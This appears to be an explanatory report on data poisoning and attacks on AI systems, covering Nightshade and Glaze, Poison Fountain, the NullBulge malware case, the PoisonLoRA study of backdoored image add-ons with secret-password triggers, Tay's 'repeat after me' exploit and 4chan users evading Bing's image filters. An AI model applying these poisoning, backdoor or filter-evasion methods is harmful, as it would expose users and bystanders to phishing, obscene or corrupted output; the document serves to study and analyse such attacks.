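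Artists also have a reason to avoid disturbing images, because the words they want to defend are often their own names or characters they own. If a generator returned bananas for "Karla Ortiz", only the company would look foolish, but if it returned corpses, Ortiz's name would become associated with them. Shan and colleagues imagine Disney using Nightshade on its pictures of Cinderella, and no studio would want its own princess associated with horrors. Because the damage spreads to related words, a disturbing image planted under "fantasy art" could also become attached to the name of Michael Whelan, who had no part in the poisoning.

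Disturbing content would probably also increase the legal risk, which is unclear even when the poisoned model only produces cats. In Stuff's *Is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* (2026), an essay first published on The Conversation, three researchers at Monash University in Australia write that criminal penalties may apply under British or American computer misuse laws. They add that interfering with a model would likely breach the AI company's terms of service. Breen's *This Free Tool 'Poisons' AI Models* reports that some critics already compare Nightshade to "illegal" hacking. An artist can answer that the picture was theirs to alter and that nobody had to take it. That argument is decent when the result is a cat, but it would sound much weaker from someone who had deliberately exposed strangers to sexual or violent images, and who might face quite different charges if some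 of those strangers were children.

And for an activist who only wants a shocking example to publish, a jailbreak would be quicker.

These reasons apply to artists who want a licensing deal and use their own names in public, but not to everyone who claims to be on the artists' side. The hacking group NullBulge also said it acted for artists, while attacking people who run image software at home. And so many people use the tools that nobody can be sure they all think like Ortiz or Zhao. Still, disturbing pictures serve the purposes of artists like these badly, and the people who speak for them have never asked for such pictures.

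### Downloads and damage

People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days. By mid-2025, Glaze and Nightshade had almost nine million downloads combined, according to the University of Cambridge. That is a lot for research software, and it shows that many artists are worried, but it is little evidence of how much poison has reached a model.

The download total includes Glaze, which doesn't try to corrupt base models. One person may also account for several downloads, since the programs get updates. Glaze's home page, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, now offers version 2.2. Some people will have tried a program once and given up. In the team's tests, Nightshade took an average of 94 seconds per picture on a powerful graphics card. MediaNama also reports the makers' warning that the changes are more visible on flat colors and smooth backgrounds, which would bother anyone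 who draws cartoons. The poisoned pictures that people do post must then be scraped and get through filtering before they can affect a model.

There seems to be no public evidence that Nightshade has damaged a model in commercial use. Shan and colleagues poisoned their own copies of models. They report downloads and interest from companies in creative industries, but no damage to anyone's product. The lack of reports isn't strong evidence that Nightshade has failed, since a company that found poison could go back to an earlier version of its model and say nothing. But image generators have kept improving since 2024, so any harm has been too small for customers to notice.

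The threat of poisoning could also work without damaging any model, if developers began paying for pictures because they feared poisoned ones. This effect would be hard to separate from that of lawsuits.

Developers now have ways to deal with the poison too. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used the protection tools to make many poisoned pictures, then trained a system to recognize the pattern the tools leave. It detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and wrongly flagged no clean ones. It can also estimate the hidden change and remove it.

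LightShed's ability to remove the poison hurts artists more than its ability to detect it. Shan and colleagues foresaw that developers might learn to spot Nightshade, and argued that this would be a kind of victory, because a developer who throws out every poisoned picture is no longer training on the artist's work. LightShed lets the developer clean the picture and train on it after all. Nightshade then only adds the expense of running every scraped picture through another program, which might still count as the small incremental price in the original plan.

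Foerster and colleagues say they meant their work to warn artists and encourage better tools, and they have offered the code only on request and for research. Other teams could presumably build something similar. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary image-editing models can defeat protection schemes in general. It also points out that artists can't update a picture's protection once the picture is online, while people who want to remove the protection can wait for better methods.

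Glaze has similar trouble. Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion*, studied a method for teaching a model one new subject from a handful of pictures, the kind of small-scale training that Glaze tries to disrupt. They compressed the pictures, skipped the stages of training where the poison had the most influence, and focused the training on the subject rather than the background. Together these steps countered six different poisons better than earlier defenses did. Because the study concerns the kind of training Glaze targets, it is only weak evidence about Nightshade.

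Glaze's makers have updated it at least once to resist a new attack, and they never promised permanent protection. Scientific American describes an artist called Zakuga who found some peace of mind in using such tools, although experts warned in the same article that the tools are not a long-term solution. Citing earlier research, Wilkowski (2026) argues in the Polish essay *AI poisoning* that they give artists a false sense of security, since an artist has to settle on one protection while a copyist can try every known way around it. Wilkowski also asks whether a tool designed for Midjourney and Stable Diffusion would have any effect on newer systems such as GPT or Gemini, and nobody seems to have published an answer.

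### Poisoned code and poisoned fonts

In 2026 the idea spread from pictures to text and computer code, and some of its new supporters want more than a license fee. Poison Fountain, which appeared in January, gives website owners links to hide in their pages that lead scrapers to an endless supply of corrupted training data. The project wants to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" because its members regard such systems as a threat to the human species, according to Futurism, which cites The Register. Red Hot Cyber reports that five people are involved and that some of them work for major American AI companies, although the method requires no inside access.

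Research on language models that Anthropic published in October 2025 encouraged the project. OATML's *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a summary from a research group at the University of Oxford, reports that the same small number of documents could plant hidden behavior in models of very different sizes, even though the largest had learned from more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. Stuff gives the number as 250 and concludes that so few documents could compromise the output of a model of any size, which overstates the finding a little. A hidden behavior responds to a trigger that hardly ever appears in clean data, so the clean data doesn't counteract the poison. Making a model worse at programming in general would mean outweighing all the good code it learns from, and the study doesn't show that a few hundred documents can do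 that.

The Poison Fountain activists openly want to do damage, and they chose code with logic errors that are difficult to detect. Shocking text would be easier to filter out and would not make the model less capable.

ShieldFont, a free typeface released in July by the Brazilian studio Seneda & Abrucio and the Danish type foundry Playtype, is closer to Nightshade in spirit. The source code of a page that uses it contains altered words, but the font displays the correct ones, so people read the real text while most scrapers collect the false text. According to Creative Bloq's *Type designers have created a free font that "poisons" AI*, 55.8% of the protected passages in the makers' tests no longer made the same factual claim. The founders say that it "is not an anti-AI project" and that they object only to the idea that publishing something means consenting to its use. They admit that someone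 determined to copy one site could work out the substitutions.

TechSpot adds that when the studio ran protected text through a filter used to build a large public training set, only about one in ten of the passages that had passed before protection still passed. That mostly helps writers who want to stay out of training data, but it leaves little text to poison a model with.

The font also unintentionally misleads blind people, because the software they use reads the page's source code aloud, including the false words. ShieldFont includes a trial feature to give them the real text, but the problem shows that even careful activists with a limited aim can mislead people who have nothing to do with AI companies.

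### Is it civil disobedience?

The Monash researchers think that data poisoning is sometimes a form of civil disobedience, which the philosopher John Rawls called "one of the stabilising devices of a constitutional system". They compare it to sabotage by workers in labor disputes, such as hotel staff putting salt in the sugar bowls, and argue that it may be justified if companies violate people's rights with the state's approval. Thomson, a researcher in visual communication, makes a similar case and compares poisoning to the make-up patterns that some artists designed to confuse facial recognition. On this view, poisoning is a response to an intrusion on artists' moral rights, and it is a mistake to treat it as a technical fault to fix.

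Rawls's definition of civil disobedience fits only partly. He meant a public act by people who accept the legal consequences to show that they respect the law in general. Zhao, Shan and Ortiz act publicly, and Shan told Chicago magazine that his personal risk mattered less than what was at stake. But the poison in each picture works only because nobody can see it, and the organizer of Poison Fountain who spoke to The Register stayed anonymous. An artist who posts an altered version of their own picture may also be breaking no law. In that case, the poison is closer to a lock on a door, or perhaps dye in banknotes, than to disobedience.

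The most serious objection to poisoning is that it could harm bystanders. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, published in August 2026, makes this argument while accepting that artists have a real grievance. Large AI companies filter their data heavily, so the poison may do little to them. Hospitals, banks and government agencies often use models with narrower training data and fewer checks, and a medical assistant that is wrong about a single illness could hurt somebody. The Monash researchers concede part of this, writing that people trust AI systems too much, so poisoning could add to the harms it is meant to protest.

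The objection to Nightshade is weaker than it first looks. Nightshade affects only pictures, and getting a cat instead of a dog is unlikely to injure anyone. The artist also shares the picture for people to look at, and it does damage only if a developer trains on it without permission. Poison Fountain is harder to defend because it produces bad data solely for someone to train on, and faulty code can end up in software that people depend on.

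Wilkowski doubts that any of this is effective resistance, because protecting one artist's pictures changes nothing for the industry and companies will adapt to each new trick. In Wilkowski's view, an attack would matter only if it made AI useless for at least some of its most critical purposes. But failures in those uses would do the most harm to bystanders, so an activist who attacked them would find it much harder to claim to be on the public's side.

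## Attacks on people who run open image models: NullBulge and PoisonLoRA

Ryan Mitchell Kramer, a man in Santa Clarita, California, hid malware in a program for making AI art and used it to steal passwords and files. He posed as a group of hackers called NullBulge, which claimed in June 2024 to be attacking people who make AI pictures at home in order to discourage AI art. Prosecutors and reporters describe theft and threats, but none mentions any change to the pictures his victims made.

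Many people who run Stable Diffusion at home use a free interface called ComfyUI. They add features to it with extensions, also called custom nodes, that strangers write and share. An extension is a program, so it can, for example, read saved passwords. A weights-only format like SafeTensors can't prevent this, because an extension has to contain code to work.

### From an art program to Disney's files

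The main facts come from Kramer's plea agreement, as summarized in a May 2025 press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, *Santa Clarita Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Hacking Disney Employee’s Computer*. In early 2024, Kramer posted a program on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and on other platforms. He presented it as a tool for making AI art, but it contained a malicious file that gave him access to the computers of people who downloaded it.

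One of them, in April or May, was a Walt Disney Company employee using a personal computer. The employee stored passwords for personal and work accounts in an online account. Kramer could now open that account, and he used it to get into Disney's Slack, its staff messaging service, and download about 1.1 terabytes of confidential data from thousands of channels.

In July he wrote to the employee by email and on the chat service Discord, pretending to belong to a Russian hacktivist group, and threatened to publish what he had taken. The employee didn't answer. On July 12 Kramer released the Disney files, together with the employee's bank, medical and personal information. He also admitted that at least two other people had downloaded the program and that he had gained access to their computers and accounts.

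Kramer pleaded guilty to two felonies, accessing a computer to obtain information and threatening to damage a protected computer, each with a maximum sentence of five years. According to MyNewsLA, he was sentenced to one year and three months in prison. Hoodline's *Santa Clarita Man Sentenced For Disney Slack Hack* (2026) dates the hearing to May 15, 2026.

### Did he hijack the extension or publish it?

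The first reports disagreed about where the malware came from. 404 Media's *Hackers Target AI Users With Malicious Stable Diffusion Tool on GitHub* identified the program as ComfyUI_LLMVISION, an extension that let people use the language models GPT-4 and Claude 3 inside ComfyUI. An archived copy of its GitHub page from June 9, 2024 showed the notice "COMPROMISED BY NULLBULGE GROUP" and a taunt about releasing AI tools on "such a weakly secured account". If the notice was true, NullBulge had broken into the account of the innocent developer who made the extension. The security company SentinelOne's analysis, *NullBulge*, also describes the extension as compromised.

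But vpnMentor's *ComfyUI Users Targeted by Malicious Custom Node* (2024), published on the same day as the archived copy, gives a different account. Its researchers examined the code and reported that the Reddit user u/AppleBotzz had uploaded the extension, which looked helpful but stole browser passwords and other private information, though ComfyUI itself was safe.

Kramer's plea agreement mostly settles the question in vpnMentor's favor. He admitted that he posted the program himself in early 2024, and the Disney employee had downloaded it by the end of May, before anyone archived the notice about a break-in. The notice was therefore probably part of the deception. It made the account's owner look like another victim, which gave people less reason to ask who the owner was.

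Prosecutors didn't name the extension, so some doubt remains. The connection comes from 404 Media's *Man Who Hacked Disney With Malicious AI Tool Pleads Guilty*, which treats Kramer's program and the ComfyUI extension as the same thing but still describes the tool as compromised. Kramer may have posted more than one program, since "a program for creating AI art" is a loose description of an extension that connects to language models. His admission that he posted the program also doesn't prove that he wrote all of it. Still, the evidence fits an attacker who published his own malicious tool much better than one who hijacked somebody else's.

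### The artists' cause

NullBulge said it believed that "AI-generated artwork is detrimental to the creative industry and should be discouraged". Many artists who use Nightshade would agree, but unlike them, NullBulge also sold stolen passwords.

A SentinelOne researcher named Walter told TechTarget that NullBulge's targets included religious organizations with no connection to AI, such as the Fellowship of Companies for Christ International. NullBulge also sold stolen login data and OpenAI API keys on hacker forums. The keys let buyers use OpenAI's services at someone else's expense. Walter concluded that the activist identity was a tool for making money. SentinelOne also found that NullBulge used customized versions of LockBit, ransomware that locks victims' files until they pay, but Walter had seen no evidence that anyone had paid.

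Money is the most likely motive, but the evidence for it is incomplete. In their summary of the plea, prosecutors describe threats to publish the data but don't mention a demand for payment, and they cover only part of what SentinelOne attributed to NullBulge. In *Man Pleads Guilty To Disney Slack Hack Attack*, an article for the legal website FindLaw, Yona calls the attack the work of a single person "with unclear motives". Kramer may have wanted attention as well as money. He is less likely to have wanted to help artists, since publishing an employee's medical records doesn't help them.

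An attacker's own explanation is therefore poor evidence of motive, especially when the attacker is anonymous. Anyone can claim to act for artists, and the claim can make an ordinary theft look like a protest.

### Why he left the pictures alone

Kramer had access to people who use AI art tools, which most would-be poisoners lack, and he claimed a reason to spoil their pictures. He could have done so without knowing anything about training a model, because someone who controls a computer can replace a finished picture with another. A request for a landscape could have returned a slogan about stolen art, or something gruesome.

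A gruesome picture would have ruined the theft by making victims suspicious of whatever they had installed last. Kramer needed them to keep using their computers normally while he went through their accounts. A picture would also have given him no further access, while a stolen password could lead to something more valuable, as it did at Disney.

For an attacker who wants money, malware is a better choice than poisoning. It also suits someone who only wants to frighten people, because it can show any picture at any time, whatever the victim types. Other criminals have used interest in AI in the same way, without needing a working image model. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found more than 30 fake AI websites promoted by thousands of ads since mid-2024, according to Google Cloud. Most of the ads ran on Facebook, some of them from accounts that the criminals had taken over.

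Kramer's case is documented, with a named attacker, real victims and an admitted method, but it involved malware rather than poisoning. The terms used for these attacks can mislead. SentinelOne calls NullBulge's method "poisoning the well", meaning that NullBulge put malicious code where people download software. The AI Incident Database's *NullBulge* (2024) entry has "AI-Powered Malware" in its heading, although AI reportedly served as bait in the Disney theft.

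This is also only one case, and Kramer probably wasn't a sincere opponent of AI art. Someone who was, with the same access, might have tampered with the images.

### PoisonLoRA

Attackers can't always use malware. Sharing sites such as Civitai let people generate pictures on the site's own computers using add-ons other users have uploaded, and a well-run site loads strangers' weights without running their programs. Chen and colleagues tested what an attacker could do with weights alone, in an attack they call PoisonLoRA. Their paper is in the November 2026 proceedings of CCS, a major computer security conference.

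A LoRA adjusts a model's weights without overwriting them. Each layer of the model contains a large table of weights, and the LoRA adds a second table of corrections to it. The LoRA file can be as small as 2 megabytes because it stores only two much smaller tables, which multiply to produce the corrections. The user picks a strength, usually between 0 and 1, and the layer uses its original weights plus the strength times the corrections.

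Users change an add-on's strength, switch models and merge add-ons, any of which may stop the hidden behavior from working. Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this by training the add-on to keep working even after the most damaging small change to its numbers.

The team tested two kinds of hidden behavior. In the first, an ordinary word in the prompt adds something to the picture. "Sportswear" adds a Nike logo, and "sexy" adds the address of a phishing site, which tricks people into giving away passwords or payment details. In the second, the add-on can make sexual or bloody pictures, but only when the prompt contains a secret password chosen by the attacker. The team hid each behavior in copies of five popular add-ons and generated 500 pictures for each test.

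| Hidden behavior | What the user types | Success rate across five add-ons |
|---|---|---|
| Nike logo | "Sportswear" and the add-on's usual style word | 91% to 96% |
| Phishing address | "Sexy" and the add-on's usual style word | 86% to 98% |
| Sexual picture | The secret password | 85% to 99% |
| Bloody picture | The secret password | 90% to 100% |

Hiding the logo or the address took 17 to 25 minutes of computing and fewer than 20 example pictures. The password version took about 17 seconds and needed no pictures. People who compared pictures from tampered and clean add-ons found them about equally good, so a user would have no obvious reason to avoid a tampered one.

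### On the real platforms

The team also uploaded tampered add-ons to Civitai and to Liblib, a similar Chinese site. They tested only the logo and the phishing address there, because the platforms' rules prohibit experiments with sexual and violent content. Neither site flagged the files. The team found only one check on the files themselves, which looked for copies of existing add-ons.

Chen and colleagues summarize the success rate as about 100% on both sites. That is fair for the logo on Civitai, which appeared in 96% to 100% of pictures across five add-ons. The phishing address was less reliable, but its success rates were still high for an attack. They ranged from 85% to 100% on Civitai and from 87% to 93% across five models on Liblib. The Liblib rate fell to 77% when the team changed the sampler, the procedure that removes noise from the picture step by step.

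Chen and colleagues kept the files private and deleted them afterward, so no stranger used them or could report them. The test therefore doesn't show whether the files would have stayed online, and the team doesn't claim that the attack would survive user reports or later checks by the platform.

The hidden behavior also survived merging. The team combined a tampered add-on with a clean one, combined the result with another, and continued for up to five merges. The logo and the phishing address still appeared every time. The paper's abstract gives "more than 5" merges, but the results stop at five. The team gave the add-ons equal weight in each merge, which helped the attacker. In a separate test, the team gave a clean add-on one and a half times the weight of the tampered one, and the phishing address appeared in only 22% to 75% of pictures, depending on the style words in the prompt. Strength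 also matters, as the address never appeared at half strength with any of four different add-ons.

An attacker also needs people to download the file. Chen and colleagues suggest copying the style of a popular paid add-on and giving the copy away free. In a small pilot, harmless lookalikes of popular add-ons attracted more than 100 downloads and creations within 24 hours. This shows that strangers will quickly try a copy of a popular style, but not how they would react to a tampered one. That total is also tiny compared with the 1.1 million downloads of an oil-painting add-on that the team copied in its tests.

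Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* that attackers might reach more people through public rankings. They show that tampered models, including image generators, can still perform well enough to rank near the top of the lists people use to choose a model.

Platforms could inspect the weights instead of the preview pictures, but the existing tools aren't ready. The best detector that Chen and colleagues tried, PEFTGuard, caught all 50 tampered add-ons in one test but also flagged 16 of the 50 clean ones. When it faced a kind of attack it hadn't trained on, it flagged 22 of 50 clean ones. Even at the lower rate, a platform that checked as many add-ons as Civitai trains in a month would get more than 270,000 false alarms. Searching for the hidden trigger took over 24 hours of computing for a single add-on. The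 search never found the exact word, though it made a tampered add-on produce fragments of text that looked like a web address.

### Four motives, and only one that needs a shock

Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons why somebody might do this, which they describe as "plausible attacker incentives, not a required assumption". The attack works whatever the reason, but the reasons strongly affect whether anyone will try it. Most of them don't require a picture that would upset an ordinary user.

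Phishing is the most believable attack. In one of the paper's examples, an add-on imitates the art style of a popular game. A player uses it to make a picture of their own character with a rare weapon, and a QR code in the corner offers free in-game currency. The offer fits what the player is doing, so it doesn't look like spam. But the player can't click on a link inside a picture, so they have to scan the code or type the address. The criminals behind the fake AI websites could simply buy an ad instead. The phishing also works only if the player likes the picture, which rules out gore.

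Covert advertising also depends on a pleasant picture. It is attractive because the logo might look accidental. One popular model, with no add-on, already drew Nike products in 13.8% of pictures when the prompt included "sportswear", so an advertiser could blame extra logos on chance. A company as large as Nike would risk a scandal for very little gain, but a small brand or a political campaign might find the idea more tempting.

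The third motive is selling access to sexual pictures. The seller would hide the ability to make them in a popular add-on and charge people for the password. The model has been tampered with, but the buyer wants the picture, as a jailbreaker does. Ordinary users who don't know the password would hardly ever see one. I doubt this would make much money, since people can already make sexual pictures at home with open-weight models. The password would mainly be useful on a platform's own service, where filters block the obvious words, and a dissatisfied customer could post it publicly.

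Damaging a platform is the only one of the four goals that disturbing content would help. An attacker could use the password to make bloody pictures on the platform's own service, then publish them as proof that the platform is unsafe. A faked screenshot would be easier, but a journalist couldn't test it the way they could test the tampered file. Testing the file would also reveal the password, though, and the story might then be about sabotage.

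To upset ordinary users, the attacker would have to attach the bloody picture to an everyday word instead of a password. Chen and colleagues didn't test this, but it is probably possible, since Wu and colleagues made an everyday prompt return hateful memes by tampering with a whole model. It would also be much harder to hide. On the real platforms, the Nike logo sometimes appeared when nobody had typed "sportswear", up to 27% of the time with some samplers. Few people would report a stray logo, but users would report the add-on almost immediately if a mutilated body appeared that often.

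The same problem would stop the add-on from spreading through merges. A hidden advertisement can pass from one remix to the next because users like the results and share them, but a user who found a corpse in a watercolor landscape would not merge the add-on into another project.

The password version also had some effect when people used the add-ons without the password. The bloody version produced no extra bloody pictures in the main tests, but the sexual version produced up to 6 percentage points more sexual pictures than the clean add-on. The rates move in steps of two points, which suggests that each test used only about 50 pictures, so a difference of 6 points may be just three pictures. After merging with a clean add-on, the rate of sexual pictures was between 4% and 10%. A few ordinary users might therefore get a sexual picture by accident, which the attacker would be trying to avoid.

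### Sharing a model merely to shock people

None of these motives covers trolls, who don't want money and have no quarrel with the platform, but would upload a tampered cartoon style because they think it would be funny to ruin someone's picture of a cat. The reporting on NullBulge contains no example of this, and the earlier attacks on image models that Chen and colleagues describe were all research, so there is no documented case here comparable to Kramer's.

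The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that this never happens. Suppose a hobbyist downloads a watercolor add-on, asks for a cat and gets a horrible picture. The hobbyist will probably delete the file and perhaps leave an angry comment. If enough people complain, the platform removes the page. Nobody calls the police or a newspaper, so a researcher looking a year later finds nothing. The hobbyist may not suspect a prank, since badly made add-ons often produce ugly and distorted pictures.

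A troll would have little trouble getting access, and the likely punishment is a banned account. The troll can also see how people react by reading the comments under the download page.

The reward is still small for the work involved. The add-on has to be good enough for strangers to choose it over thousands of others, and most of the people it reaches will be adults who are used to strange output from these models. Trolls have reached far more people with much less effort by corrupting public data, where everyone could see the result at once. Anyone who does try this on home users will most likely be a hobbyist who already makes add-ons and can poison one in an evening.

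## Trolls who corrupted public data: Tay and vandalised maps

Trolls have made computer systems show offensive material to people who never asked for it. Their best-known target is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on March 23, 2016 and took offline about 16 hours later. Two cases from 2018 are more like the poisoning of an image generator, because the people who saw the offensive material had only opened a map or asked their phone a question.

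### Tay

Microsoft gave Tay the manner of a teenage girl and designed it to pick up language from the people who wrote to it. Users of /pol/, the "Politically Incorrect" board on 4chan, noticed it the day it launched. Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog, reconstructed what happened from their posts. The first thread about Tay appeared at 11:00, and for almost six hours people sent the bot offensive messages more or less at random. They got some laughs, but the blog argues that they didn't corrupt the bot. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered that Tay would copy whatever followed the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later somebody posted instructions on /pol/.

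That command explains much of Tay's worst output. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) looked through Tay's tweets, more than 96,000 of them, and found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had typed. A troll could dictate a slur, then screenshot the reply so that it looked like the Microsoft chatbot's own opinion. This is closer to a jailbreak than to poisoning, since the model could repeat the troll's words without learning anything.

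Observers disagree about how much Tay also learned from the trolls. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) argues that the bot absorbed some of their language and used it unprompted. In its example, a user innocently asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay answered that Gervais "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism".

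That example is weaker than it looks. According to Exploring Possibility Space, it reads like the clumsy sentences that such bots often assemble from a large stock of ordinary text, which could connect Hitler with atheism without any help from trolls. The blog first claimed that the dictated phrases entered Tay's language system and came back later, which would have been poisoning, but an update withdrew this claim for lack of evidence that Tay reused them. However, it was written without access to Tay's code, and many of the surviving examples are screenshots that trolls chose to share, which may leave out the preceding message.

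Microsoft's public statements did not settle the question. In the first, quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, the company blamed "a coordinated effort by some users". The next day Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research arm, apologized and said the company had stress-tested Tay. He attributed the failure to a "critical oversight" but, as The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft's fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) noted, didn't say what Microsoft had overlooked. Tay therefore fits only loosely into the lists of poisoning incidents that often include it, such as Hershkovitz's.

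Exploring Possibility Space gives a clearer but much smaller example of learning. It quotes a developer whose own chatbot became casually racist within a day or two of going online. The developer traced the problem through the logs to one abusive user. Months later the bot had mostly recovered but still occasionally made a racist remark. This is one person's comment on a web forum, but it describes real poisoning by a user who only had to keep talking to the bot.

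Trolls could also use Tay to target a chosen victim, which they could not do with a poisoned image model. Zoë Quinn, a game developer and frequent target of online abuse, posted a screenshot of Tay insulting Quinn after another user prompted it.

### New York's name for four hours

OpenStreetMap is a free map of the world that anyone can edit. On August 10, 2018, a user changed New York's name to "Jewtropolis" and renamed several landmarks after alt-right and neo-Nazi memes, according to The Map Room's *Anti-Semitic Map Vandalism Strikes Mapbox* (2018). OpenStreetMap's *OSM condemns recent anti-semitic vandalism* (2018) explains that the project publishes every edit immediately and relies on its community to undo the bad ones. The community undid these edits within two hours and blocked the vandal.

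By then the edits had entered the review queue at Mapbox, a company that supplies maps to other businesses. Its software flagged the new name on August 16, but a human reviewer approved it by mistake. The name went live on August 30, almost three weeks after OpenStreetMap corrected it. People who opened Snapchat, Foursquare or the bicycle-rental app Citi Bike that morning saw the slur in place of the city's name.

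According to Mapbox's own account, Gundersen's *Zero tolerance for hate speech*, the name appeared at 8:30 UTC (4:30 a.m. in New York) and stayed up for four hours. Mapbox fixed it 57 minutes after a customer reported it, so it had probably been public for about three hours before anyone complained. Some phones may have shown it for longer because they had saved a copy of the map.

Mapbox's software flagged the edit because it changed the label of a major place. It did not treat the word "Jew" as an extra warning sign, since many legitimate labels contain it. One person made the final decision, and Gundersen admits that this made a human "a single point of failure". The job must also have been monotonous. Mapbox reviewed about 70,000 changes on an average day and blocked around 50 incidents of vandalism, so a reviewer could approve hundreds of harmless changes before seeing a bad one. Villarreal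 (2018), in *Hack causes major apps to show anti-Semitic name*, reports that the same person had attempted more than 80 changes. Mapbox says it stopped all the others.

Jeffrey, writing for TechSpot, gives the vandal's username as MedwedianPresident and reports that the same user also renamed the Manhattan Bridge "Ku Klux Klan Highway". OpenStreetMap's block notice, *MedwedianPresident blocked by naoliv*, lists a duration of 19 years. Mapbox said it would pass what it knew to law enforcement, but none of these reports gives a real name or a stated motive. The names suggest that the vandal hated Jews, enjoyed shocking people, or both.

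### Siri and the president

On Thanksgiving 2018, some people who asked Siri, Apple's voice assistant, "Who is Donald Trump?" got a picture of a penis. Vandals had replaced the portrait on Trump's Wikipedia page with it, and Siri took the picture from there. This is the closest real case here to a corrupted image generator, because a harmless question produced an obscene picture and the user had no way to know why. But Siri only fetched the picture rather than generating it.

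iMore's *Apple swaps Siri to web results when Trump prank whacks Wikipedia* reports a Wikipedia administrator's description of the vandalism. For about two hours and five minutes, three accounts kept inserting the picture and other editors kept removing it. Wikipedia blocked all three accounts and found that two had been hijacked, so their owners were probably not involved. The vandals are unknown. Using stolen accounts takes more effort than the map edit did, but far less skill than training a model.

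How long Siri showed the picture is less certain. The administrator understood that Siri read Wikipedia in real time, so its answer changed whenever the page did. 9to5Mac thought it more likely that Siri had picked up the page while it was vandalised and hadn't refreshed it, and found that the picture appeared in only some regions. USA Today reproduced the problem on Thursday evening, according to its story on the website of KHOU, a Houston television station. Apple stopped showing images for the question later that day and had fixed the page by Friday morning.

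Wikipedia's editors removed the picture each time it appeared. Apple's system apparently had no effective check between the live page and the phone. Even a delay of a few hours might have kept the picture away from most users. Mapbox had both a delay and a check, but they failed because somebody approved the edit.

### Why so few of these tricks suit an image generator

Many people are willing to vandalise shared data, so if few people poison image models, the reason probably isn't a lack of vandals. The Wikimedia Foundation estimated in 2018 that about 2.5% of daily edits to Wikipedia were vandalism (Poynter, 2018). *Can we validate every change on OSM* (2018), a State of the Map conference talk, put the figure for OpenStreetMap at 0.2% of some 30,000 sets of changes a day, or about 60. In April 2024, OpenStreetMap's operators had to discard saved map images with abusive labels after correcting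 the underlying data, according to the OpenStreetMap forum thread *The "OSM Standard tile layer" looks wrong (white lines, abusive comments etc.)*.

A more likely reason is that the reward comes too late. Tay's trolls got a reply almost at once, and the Wikipedia vandals could have checked their work by asking an iPhone about Trump. Someone who posts poisoned pictures has to wait for a developer to collect them, train a model and release it, which may take months or never happen. The troll would also have to keep trying the targeted prompt on new models to see whether the poison had worked, and even a horrible picture could have some other cause.

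That wait would be particularly unrewarding on 4chan. *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces* (Gaba and De Cristofaro, 2025) describes it as a site where posts are short-lived and most users have no lasting name. By the time the model came out, the thread announcing the plan would be long gone, and nobody would know who deserved the credit.

The map case complicates this argument. The vandal saw the new name on OpenStreetMap immediately, but the effect that made the news came 20 days later, through another company's mistake. The vandal didn't control that effect and may not have expected it. So a troll can cause delayed damage without being patient, by spending a few minutes on an edit and forgetting about it. Hershkovitz similarly says that poisoning in general may require only leaving corrupted material where future systems are likely to take it in.

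This is a decent reason to expect that trolls will sometimes try to poison training data on a whim, but a weaker reason to expect them to succeed. A map stores a label and displays it unchanged, so one bad edit is enough to vandalise it. Corrupting an image model takes many poisoned pictures that get past a developer's filters, and a troll who wants a quick laugh has no reason to do that much work.

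An image generator that fetched reference pictures from the live web for each prompt would be open to much the same trick as Siri, and a troll could see the result within minutes. A model that learned continuously from its users, as Microsoft intended Tay to do, would also reward trolls sooner. Trolls can already get a quicker reward by uploading a tampered add-on.

### Prompting for hateful pictures

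Trolls who want hateful pictures can simply ask an image generator for them. The best-documented campaign began on 4chan in October 2023, soon after Microsoft's free Bing Image Creator started using DALL-E 3. Media Matters, a media watchdog group, says DALL-E 3 became available to all Bing users on October 3. Two days later, 404 Media's *4chan Uses Bing to Flood the Internet With Racist Images* reported on the campaign. The thread read, "We're making propaganda for fun. Join us, it's comfy." It linked to a guide with instructions to generate pictures, add captions and post them on Telegram, Twitter and Instagram.

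Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023) reports that the guide also showed examples of good and bad memes and recommended ones that were funny, provocative and easy to understand. The pictures Bellingcat saw included antisemitic caricatures of Orthodox Jews carrying out the September 11 attacks. Bellingcat counted 254 posts on /pol/ that mentioned the tool's address in less than a week. Media Matters found hundreds of posts that linked to the tool and drew more than 100,000 replies in total, many of which included what looked like an AI image. The number of replies roughly indicates how much attention posters could get, but not how many people outside 4chan saw the pictures.

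Microsoft told Bellingcat that some people were using the tool "in ways that were not intended" and that it was adding filters. Users responded by teaching one another how to get around the filters. GNET (2023), a research network on extremism and technology, argues that the scale was new, because a few people could now produce endless variations of one picture and overwhelm moderators. A poisoned model would also produce many pictures, but the troll couldn't choose their captions or when and where they appeared.

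The practice continued into 2024. Gaba and De Cristofaro studied roughly 900 pictures from April to July of that year and identified 66 as AI-generated. Of these, 28.8% contained racist elements, 28.8% were antisemitic and 9.1% used Nazi imagery. These percentages are a poor estimate of what 4chan users make in general, because the sample is small and most of the 900 pictures were posted by a Twitter account known for sharing /pol/ material. Only a little over 100 came directly from 4chan.

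According to the same study, the "memetic warfare" threads on /pol/ also included guides to fine-tuning image models for particular styles. At least some of these people apparently know how to alter a model, and they already share the Happy Merchant and Pepe pictures that the laboratory team made a poisoned model produce for the prompt "a photo of a cat". But the study describes them using that knowledge to make their own pictures, which lets them choose the joke and see people react.

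## A school app that gave children sexualised pictures without any known attacker

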